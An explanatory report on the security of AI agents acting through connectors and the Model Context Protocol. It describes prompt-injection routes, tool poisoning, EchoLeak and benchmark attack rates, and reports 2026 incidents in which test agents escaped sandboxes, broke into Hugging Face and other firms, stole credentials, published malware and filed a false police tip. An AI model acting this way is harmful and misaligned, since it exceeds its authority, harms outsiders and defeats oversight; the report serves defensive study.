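# The safety of AI agents that act on live networks through connectors and tools

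## What is a connected AI agent, and what happens when it acts on a live system?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act as well as write. A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. In an agent, some of the text the model produces is a request for an action, such as searching a mailbox or changing a database record. Ordinary software carries out the request and passes the result back to the model, which then produces the next request. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done. A connected agent has links to services that a company or a person relies on every day, such as email, file storage, customer records or a payment system.

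Nobody has settled the definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, makes do with a loose one: an agent is a system that pursues goals for a user with the help of external tools. The border with chatbots is fuzzy, because chatbots now use tools too. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared two OpenAI products in the week before 11 June 2026. At least one tool came into use in 60.3% of turns with Codex, an agent for programming and office work, and in 21.9% of turns with ChatGPT. (A turn is one request from the user and everything the system does in reply.)

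Large companies have adopted AI agents faster than small ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) describes a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. These figures are self-reported, and "scaling" can refer to coding assistants for programmers as well as agents with access to customer accounts.

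Firms seem less sure about the further step of letting an agent change a working system without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey by the news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already allowed some of these changes with only automated checks, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in the July survey. Because the drop was so steep for a single month, some of it is probably due to differences in who responded.

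### The loop

On each pass through the loop, the model receives one long text containing the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The harness is the software that assembles this text, executes the model's requests and applies limits. When the next step needs a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a technical standard explained below, the name is "get_weather" and the argument is "New York". The reply is text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The harness, not the model, sends the call to the weather service and adds the reply to the text for the next pass. Because every action goes through the harness, the Frontier Model Forum calls it a natural control point for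 monitoring, logging and enforcement.

Tool results reach the model in the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledge in a March post on tool labels that language models cannot reliably tell the two apart. This weakness makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent treats text that someone has planted in a web page or an email as an instruction.

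Failures come back as text too. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends passing a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. This helps when a date was in the wrong format. But violations of business rules are in the same class of error, so an agent that hits a refund limit also receives the refusal as feedback for another attempt.

### Connectors and the Model Context Protocol

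A connector lets an agent read from an outside service and often write to it. Until late 2024, developers often had to build a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service. In November 2024 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Any application that follows MCP can use any service that also follows it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted MCP in 2025, and that December Anthropic donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation.

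MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user runs, and it contains the harness. It creates a client for each service, and each client talks to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers the functions of a service, such as a calendar or a database, as tools. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. The host also keeps the full conversation, while each server should get only the information it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. A calendar server therefore cannot read the mail or detect that an agent has copied something from it into a calendar invitation, so the host has to catch that.

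A client first requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool expects. The model chooses a tool based on the descriptions, so they steer the agent as well as document the tools. A server can limit the list to the tools that the caller's permissions cover.

On 28 July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers released a major revision. Servers no longer keep a session, which is a memory of the connection between requests. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of a server can answer it. When a task needs continuity, as with a shopping basket, the server issues an identifier that the model must return with each later call. The specification cautions that this identifier does not prove permission, so a server that identifies its callers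 should check on every call that the caller may use that basket.

The maintainers put downloads of their main development kits at nearly half a billion a month, but automated software builds download the same kits repeatedly, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of agents. The number of available servers is easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 MCP servers in Claude's public directory of connectors, which millions of people use daily.

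### One request, step by step

Suppose the support manager of an online shop asks an AI agent to "refund the customers who complained this week". The agent has connectors to the support mailbox, the order database and the payment service. A run might go as follows.

| Tool call | Credential | What comes back | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for messages since Monday | The manager's mail login | 40 emails | Nothing |
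| Look up the orders of those who complained | A shared account that can only read | Items, prices, payment references | Nothing |
| Issue a refund, 14 times | The shop's payment key | 14 confirmations | Money leaves the shop |
| Send an apology, 14 times | The manager's mail login | 14 confirmations | Customers get mail in the manager's name |

The manager didn't specify whether the week starts on Monday, whether a complaint about a badly parked delivery van counts, or whether the customer with one broken cup should get the price of the cup or of the whole tea set. The model settles each of these questions somehow, and its choices don't show up as errors because the payment service receives 14 well-formed requests.

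Connectors mostly use tokens instead of passwords. A token is a string of characters that a service issues after a user signs in and agrees to grant access. Software then sends the token with each request. It comes with a set of permissions, often called scopes, and usually an expiry date. These permissions, rather than the manager's intentions, determine what the agent can do. In the example, the payment key could refund every order the shop has ever taken, although the task required only 14 refunds.

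Companies can also grant access centrally. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, an administrator authorises a connector once, and employees inherit the access when they first log in. Employees don't have to set up the connection themselves, but they may then give an agent a task without thinking about the company system it can reach.

The payment service that receives the request may not detect that it came from an agent. Liu (2026) notes in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* that the client information in an MCP request is optional and only descriptive, and does not authenticate anyone.

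A check on the refunds could sit in several places:

- **In the host.** The application can list the 14 refunds and ask the manager to confirm. The Model Context Protocol specification states that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in the language of standards is a strong recommendation and falls short of a requirement.
- **At a gateway between client and server.** Since July, requests over the web carry the tool's name in a header, the part of a web request that network equipment can read without opening the rest. A gateway can therefore hold back every call to the refund tool. A server's developer can have selected arguments copied into headers as well, and an amount in whole cents would qualify.
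- **In the server.** The specification does require servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. A server can also answer a call with a question, in which case the client repeats the call with the user's reply attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the Model Context Protocol announcement that this would let its tools confirm with the user before running a query that would delete data.
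- **In the payment service itself**, for instance as a daily cap on refunds.

Confirming an action is separate from having permission to take it. Liu gives the example of a user who may read a calendar note. The agent receives outside text containing a request to forward a secret to a stranger, a dialog box appears, and the user clicks yes. The user's permission to read the calendar still does not cover sending anything to the stranger. Under Liu's rule, a call may run only if an active grant matches the caller, the operation and the resource. Approval can be an additional condition, but it cannot replace a missing grant. If the manager may refund up to $100 per order, clicking "confirm" should not allow a $900 refund.

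### Reading, writing, running code and spending money

Reading does not change a service, but it can still cause harm, because whatever the agent reads enters the model's context and the agent can send it out in a later email or web request. Writing ranges from adding a note to a customer's file to deleting the file. Spending is a form of writing that moves money into someone else's account, so a shop that refunds the wrong person can only ask for the money back.

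Running code is the hardest action to classify. A program can read, write or make payments, depending on its code and the credentials it can access, so a reviewer who knows only that a tool "runs code" knows very little about what a given call will do.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach external parties. Issuing a refund, for example, may not be safe to repeat. If the connection drops after the money has gone but before the confirmation arrives, an agent that tries again may pay twice. A tool with no labels is treated as the worst case on all four. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that the labels are only hints, that many servers omit them, and that a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. For a real guarantee, they point to network controls and sandboxes, which are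 isolated environments meant to keep a program's effects away from everything else.

Agents' tool use has shifted from reading towards acting. In *How are AI agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into those that perceive, those that reason and those that act by directly modifying something outside the agent. Action tools' share of use, estimated from downloads, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Downloads don't show whether agents actually called the tools, and software work accounted for 90% of them. Most of the action tools served medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception.

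### What sets a live system apart

A live system is one in real use, where an action affects real data, money or people. Programmers usually try out a change on a test copy first, which they can replace if they break it. An agent with connectors to the shop's actual mailbox and payment service has no such protection unless somebody has built it.

The best available count suggests that most of what agents do can be undone. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions took place in simulations. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where most edits are easy to reverse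 because programmers keep old versions, so the irreversible share could well be higher for agents that handle correspondence or payments. Reversibility also depends on preparation, since a deleted table is recoverable only if a backup exists.

The faster an agent acts, the less time anyone has to step in. An agent can issue 14 refunds faster than the manager can read the list. People also supervise less closely as tasks become more complex. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. One person may also have several agents to watch. Johnston and colleagues report that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more at once at some point each week.

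The agent's actions also affect the shop's customers and their banks, who never agreed to deal with an agent. The Frontier Model Forum says third parties such as merchants and host sites share responsibility for agent security, and suggests they may be able to detect the scope of an agent's authority. That looks optimistic for now, given how limited client information is in Liu's account.

### Three sources of harm

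If one of the 14 refunds, for $900, went to someone who should not have received it, this could have happened in three different ways.

An outsider may have steered the agent. One of the 40 emails contained instructions meant for the agent rather than the manager, and the agent followed them.

Alternatively, the agent may have overstepped with no attacker involved. In that case, it hit the $100 limit on the manager's account, found that it could also use an account with no limit, and did so because its task was to refund the customers. This is overreach, an action that exceeds the agent's authority in pursuit of its task. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction between attacks and harm that arises while an agent tries to fulfil a benign request.

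The remaining possibility is that the software around the model had the wrong settings. An engineer may have connected the refund tool to the live payment service by mistake instead of the test version, or left out the limit. The agent then followed its instructions with the access it had. MCP does not prevent this. According to the Forum's brief, how well MCP's access controls protect a system depends on how carefully people implement them.

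The payment service's log would look much the same in each case, showing a valid key, a well-formed request and a refund. To find the cause, an investigator needs the host's record of what the agent read and what the model wrote before the call. The causes can combine. In the Forum's example, a prompt injection does little to an agent in a tight sandbox with narrow permissions, but it could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored credentials.

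## How can outsiders steer an agent through the data and tools it uses?

The shop's AI agent reads the support mailbox, and anyone can write to that address. An outsider who wants a $900 refund can therefore send a prompt injection disguised as an ordinary complaint, without needing a password. Researchers call an injection indirect when the planted text comes in an email, a web page or a tool's reply instead of from the user. Indirect injection is the main worry for connected agents because much of what they read comes from other people.

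### Why planted text works

Older software had a related weakness. Attackers could type a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program would run it. Programmers largely solved this by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no separate input for data, so it receives the 40 emails in the same stream of text as the manager's request.

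Hosts do label the parts of that stream, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over a tool's output. But training only makes models more likely to do this, and it can fail on any given call. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) points out that training gives no outside guarantee about what the agent will execute. The labels are also coarse. The mailbox tool returns 40 emails from 40 senders as a single result, which doesn't mark the manager's note as more trustworthy than a stranger's complaint.

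Li and colleagues formally describe how each step adds the latest tool results to the context that the model receives. An attacker who can write into one result can therefore change that context, and with it the likelihood of every later action, without altering the model or the user's request.

An agent that ignored all instructions in tool results would fail at a lot of ordinary work. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails a one-time login code and asks the visitor to enter it on a confirmation page, which the agent has to do to finish the job. In the shop, the refund policy is a document full of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. So the agent has to judge whose instructions to follow on which matters, and the text is poor evidence for that, since anyone can sign an email as the manager.

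*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every attack they describe on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". This happens when an agent gives an outsider's text the authority that belongs to its principal, the party it acts for. One person sorted all the papers, which may partly explain why the attacks fit a single cause so neatly.

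The effect of planted text also depends heavily on where the agent meets it. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that depend on software run by a third party and controlled by an attacker. They put the same malicious text in three places and kept the task constant. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack worked 8.9% of the time when the text was in a debugging file, 35.6% when it was in a log, and 93.3% when it came back as feedback on something the agent had just done. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. Text in feedback is probably so effective because coding agents have to respond to error messages to be useful.

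### Four routes into the agent

An outsider can control different parts of what the agent reads and uses.

| Route | What the outsider controls | How it might look in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned content | An email, document or web page | A complaint contains a line meant for the agent |
| Misleading tool description | The text that presents a tool to the model | A parcel-tracking tool's description includes an instruction about the mailbox |
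| Malicious or compromised connector | The connector's code and replies | The parcel tracker keeps a copy of every address it receives |
| Attacker-chosen argument | One value in an otherwise proper tool call | A refund of the right amount goes to the wrong account |

The routes overlap in practice. A poisoned email, for instance, is one way for the wrong account number to get into the refund.

**Poisoned content** is the easiest route because it requires no access to the victim's systems. Attackers can plant it in customer reviews, calendar invitations, bug reports and security logs, which matter for agents that do defensive work. Some agents keep notes between sessions, and Chu describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt those notes and influence an unrelated task weeks later. An investigator who looks only at the conversation in which the damage happened would find no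 malicious email or web page.

**Misleading tool descriptions** reach the model through the list of tools that the host gives it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMCP*, define tool poisoning as embedding hidden instructions or malicious logic in these descriptions. The descriptions enter the context before any tool runs, so a poisoned one can affect how the agent uses its other tools. The US National Security Agency's assessment *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a malicious server and to a trusted connector for the messaging service WhatsApp. The malicious server's tool descriptions alone made the agent expose the user's messages through the WhatsApp connector without notifying the user, even though that connector worked as intended.

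In the same demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it later. Hou and colleagues call it a rug pull when a server changes after users have come to trust it. The NSA found that an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without further approval. A manager's review of the parcel tracker in March therefore doesn't cover any later changes.

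**A malicious or compromised connector** can do more than mislead the agent through its description, because its operator also receives whatever the agent sends it and writes whatever comes back. It may also obtain credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the official Python kit for building MCP software that could let a malicious server redirect the sign-in process and steal the login details. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

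This route can open up even if nobody is malicious at the start. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers are no longer maintained, and advises organisations to choose supported ones. However, *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) reports that coding agents install servers that appeared in their training data, including abandoned ones with serious flaws. Because training data is always somewhat out of date, a model may well recommend a server that was once popular but has since lost its maintainer.

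**An attacker-chosen argument** is a value that an attacker gets the agent to use when it calls the correct tool. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a particular bill, but text from another source leads the agent to pay $100 to a different account. A safeguard that checks only which tools the agent may use will let the payment through, because the task requires the payment tool. A manager who glances at the amount will also miss the problem, because the amount is correct. To catch it, software has to track where the account number came from and check that it was the bill, which some newer agent designs attempt to do.

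Arguments can also do damage when the server mishandles them. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, describe flaws in Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Until a fix in December 2025, the server passed certain arguments to Git without checking them properly. Anyone who could influence those arguments, including through prompt injection, could run commands with the server's privileges, which typically covered a developer's files and credentials. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports a similar mistake called server-side request forgery, which lets a caller make a server contact addresses that should be off limits. The researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found it in servers from five organisations, including Google, a large bank and the French government's digital directorate,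 so inexperience is a weak explanation for the error.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can send private data to someone who never had access to it.

Suppose the shop's agent can look up customers' addresses, read the support mailbox and send email. A stranger emails to ask for a customer's address. If the agent complies, it sends the stranger the address in an ordinary reply.

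Taking away any one of the three stops this. Without access to the address records, the agent has nothing to reveal. If it reads only messages from the shop's own staff, the stranger's request never reaches it. If it cannot send anything, it may still look up the address and write it into a draft, but the draft stays in the shop unless the manager sends it. This approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the request as an attack, which models do unreliably.

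Applying it is harder than it sounds, because a support agent, for example, needs to read complaints, look up orders and reply to customers. The ways data can get out are also easy to overlook, since they include any tool that contacts an outside address or writes somewhere outsiders can read. The NSA describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that was given access to everything its user could reach. Through that one connector, malicious or compromised tools could read material from private projects and publish it in public ones.

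More often, users put the combination together themselves. A mail connector and a customer database connector are each reasonable on their own. Neither server can detect the other, so only the host can detect that the agent now has all three.

The trifecta is about data leaks, but an agent without it can still cause other harm. For example, an agent with no access to private data could read a planted instruction and then delete files or pay the wrong person.

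### EchoLeak

The best-known example in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. The security firm Aim Security found and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

When an employee asked a question, Copilot searched for relevant material, which could include an email from outside the company. It placed the email in the same context as internal documents, where planted text could influence the answer. The application around the model then let content in the answer trigger a request to an outside address, without the employee clicking on anything or even opening the email. Microsoft had a filter meant to catch planted instructions, but the researchers' email got past it.

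Anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee was at risk, which could include mail, stored files and chat messages. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but found no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and disclosed it in June. Because Microsoft runs the service centrally, customers had nothing to install, but they also could not have patched the flaw sooner.

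All three parts of the trifecta were present. An assistant that searches a company's mail needs access to both private data and outside email, so Microsoft could most easily do without the automatic outside request.

### Flaws in MCP and the servers that use it

The NSA's main complaint in its May 2026 assessment of MCP is that adoption has run ahead of security. The specification made checking callers' identities optional, and many implementations omitted it. It offered no way to exchange permissions based on a person's role, and it left logging mostly to developers, many of whom recorded little or nothing. The agency calls the protocol's security "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

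Some of this is now out of date. The July revision of MCP makes OAuth 2.1, a version of the usual standard for issuing access tokens, mandatory, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which summarises a report by the internet company Akamai. Akamai also warned of new risks. For example, a gateway can use a request's headers to see which tool the request is for. If the header and body don't match, a gateway that relies on the header may allow a call it should have blocked.

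A new specification doesn't change servers that are already running. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tests of 414 live MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026, of which 91.8% had no OAuth. Some of them may have had little to protect, since a server that reports the weather can reasonably be open to anyone. The lack of access controls is harder to justify for the 687 tools offered on confirmed servers for running system commands. The tests found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Between two rounds of measurement, 41.6% of confirmed servers disappeared within three days.

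There is no complete count of the MCP vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, and the partial counts depend on what the researchers chose to include. He et al. searched the CVE list for records from January 2025 to February 2026 and got 119 hits. Most had nothing to do with AI, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and other fields. After removing those, along with duplicates and incomplete records, they had 24 vulnerabilities, only seven of them dated 2026. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) starts from a similar search with 116 hits and keeps 35, then adds security notices and bug reports from GitHub for a total of 53 across 45 servers. A trade press article, Forkast's *The Structural Cost of the MCP Security Crisis* (2026), put the number of CVE records at over 40 by early August.

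The CVE list probably captures a small fraction of the flaws that exist, since researchers find many more when they look for them. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used AI to examine over 19,000 collections of MCP server code for the security company Trend Micro, and estimated that between 600 and 1,650 contain exploitable flaws. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI flagged were exploitable, so raw counts from automated scans deserve suspicion. In October, Divya's *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (2026) reported 253 verified flaws on just 118 servers.

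He and colleagues rated 21 of their 24 cases critical or high in severity, though people are more likely to report serious flaws than trivial ones. Eighteen of the 24 came from failing to check input properly, a mistake much older than AI. Such flaws have patches, but installing the patch isn't always enough. On 20 October 2026 the maintainers of the official MCP kit for the TypeScript language published five security notices, including one for a flaw that could send one client's replies to another. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) points out that for three of the five, developers who install the update must also change their own code or settings.

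A CVE record normally describes a bug in a particular piece of software. A model's general tendency to follow planted text doesn't fit that format, so a company could install the patch for every CVE and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. Researchers have to attack agents and count how often the attacks succeed to measure how vulnerable they are.

### How researchers measure attacks

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs published in 2024, set the pattern for later tests. It gives an agent working tools in simulated settings, including an office and a bank, and 97 ordinary tasks such as paying a bill or arranging a meeting. In 629 security cases, the material the agent reads during a task also contains an attacker's instruction to do something else. Software then checks the state of the simulated setting to see whether the agent completed the user's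 task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

Both security and the ability to do legitimate work matter, because an agent can block every attack by refusing to do anything. Fu and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to protect coding agents by changing their instructions. General warnings about security did little. Explicit prohibitions stopped many more attacks, but the agents then refused a considerable amount of legitimate work.

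On the AgentDojo test, Li and colleagues found that an agent running the Chinese model Qwen3-max without special protection did what the attacker wanted in 21.2% of attempts (the attack success rate). They caution that results on one test do not show that an agent is safe from other kinds of attack. AgentDojo's tasks are fairly short, for example, while newer tests cover attacks through an agent's memory or over long chains of steps.

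A single success rate can also mislead because attackers can try again. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, and safeguards reduced that rate only to 57.1%. In a constrained coding setting, all 200 attempts failed.

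If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 17.8%, that chance would be 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200. The measured figure is lower, so the attempts cannot have been independent with equal odds. Some of the test scenarios were probably easy to break, while others resisted almost any number of attempts. If so, the average tells a company less about its risk than knowing whether its own use of the agent resembles the easy scenarios or the hard ones.

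Developers have since reported lower rates. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's August figures for its GPT-5.6 models, which show that indirect injections succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time on average, depending on the model. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against the model called Sol only about 0.05% of the time. At a 3% success rate, 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The Opus figures suggest that the real chance would be lower, though still far above 3%.

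Outside researchers have published much higher numbers. In October 2026, Fu and colleagues reported that ten attacks, tested across five models and four programming languages, succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). They counted a trial as a success only if the agent completed the harmful action. Those trials used a basic research harness. The attacks succeeded less often against commercial coding agents, at rates of 61.3% for OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% for Anthropic's Claude Code.

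In coding, every attack on Opus 4.6 failed in the developers' tests, but more than half succeeded against Claude Code in the study by Fu and colleagues. The two tests differ in what they give the attacker. Fu and colleagues gave the attacker control of a live component that the agent had to work with, and put the planted text where they had found it most effective. Few outsiders have that access, although a compromised supplier might. The models named in the study, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind the best models of late 2026, so the newest ones may do better. The developers' figures are averages over attacks and environments that the developers chose, and defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt.

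These percentages are not the probability that a particular company will suffer a breach, as TechRepublic notes of OpenAI's figures. That probability also depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often they can try unnoticed, and what the agent can reach when one of them succeeds.

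## What have agents done on real systems without permission?

In the best-known incidents of 2026, while working on tasks their own operators had set, agents broke into company servers, published malicious software, deleted data and sent the police a false tip about a murder. Nobody is known to have planted instructions for the agents to find. Most of the agents were being tested at OpenAI or Anthropic. The test conditions matter in judging these incidents, because developers often switch off a model's safeguards for such tests, and some of the agents had internet access they were never meant to have.

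### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a security test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

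The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and an unreleased research model of similar size, which did most of the damage. Both ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products, because the test was meant to measure their full abilities. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes cut off from the internet, but from 8 July some of them got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They found Hugging Face users' login details that were already exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to extend their access much further.

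According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, and took full control of at least one production machine. They went from a single server to administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of linked machines) in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private datasets, and republished parts of that data in public repositories on the same site. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging platform. One agent altered a private code repository, but the change never reached released software.

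The agents also stored stolen credentials and attack files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1 and which had nothing to do with the test. They took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, though Modal says its platform was never compromised. At OpenAI, heavy agent activity had already knocked out the package service on 4 July, and agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

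The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. The counts are probably a little low, because METR (2026) acknowledges that its data is missing a small fraction of the activity. METR also acknowledges that, with over a thousand very long transcripts to review, it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

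### Four break-ins during tests of Claude

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations, and a further search in August found a fourth. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the exercises.

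Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. As in OpenAI's tests, the safeguards that come with released models were off, although the models had had their normal safety training. Claude did not have to break out of anything, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

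In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this case after the others and has studied it the least.

In a test of Claude Opus 4.7, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a later assessment, published in September, Anthropic reported that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. This is one of the few tests in which an agent is known to have destroyed an outsider's data.

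**Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. It first tried to get money for a phone number to open an account there, including through credentials for online payment services. That failed, but it found another way to register. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 outside systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to access its database.

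When an unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped when it identified the company as real. Stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

The four cases came from seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from its testing and training and found nothing else as severe. In July it had attributed the break-ins mainly to the faulty set-up, but by September it also blamed the models' recklessness and their biased reading of evidence that the targets were real.

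### A test with the internet deliberately on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident with Claude Mythos 5 in July. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the researchers had enabled internet access on purpose and disabled the model's cyber safeguards.

With that access, the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute found no resulting real-world harm and said the model had not escaped its sandbox. The lack of an escape is only partly reassuring, because a sandboxed agent with internet access can still act on outside systems.

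### Forms, fees and a false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder cases from its evaluations and its staff's use of Claude. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, and rates the real-world impact as minimal. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

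The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026) identifies the models involved in each case. Claude Mythos Preview exploited software flaws to run commands on a university's server. Claude Mythos 5 accessed data without the required token or payment. Both Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 bypassed limits on their web-fetching tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's smaller models) and a less advanced research model submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

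One of those forms went to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July, when Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a tip form. The model's instructions prohibited entering personal data, creating accounts, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not cover forms in general. The model posed as a witness and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page.

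The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police was marked as spam, but it could have wasted detectives' time or pointed them towards an innocent person. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The Hacker News also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents filled out 20 visa applications on the State Department's website. The applications were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

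Sending the tip was closer than the break-ins to the work that companies give connected agents. Haiku 4.5 filled in a public form, much as the shop's agent might fill in a refund request, and needed no stolen password or software flaw to do it.

### The Australian health site and other public databases

Several of OpenAI's other incidents appear to have started with requests for obscure facts. *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026) gives examples such as the price of medicines in Australia and the average earnings of Americans with a master's degree in 2014. Agents that could not find the answer in public sources sometimes tried to access restricted ones.

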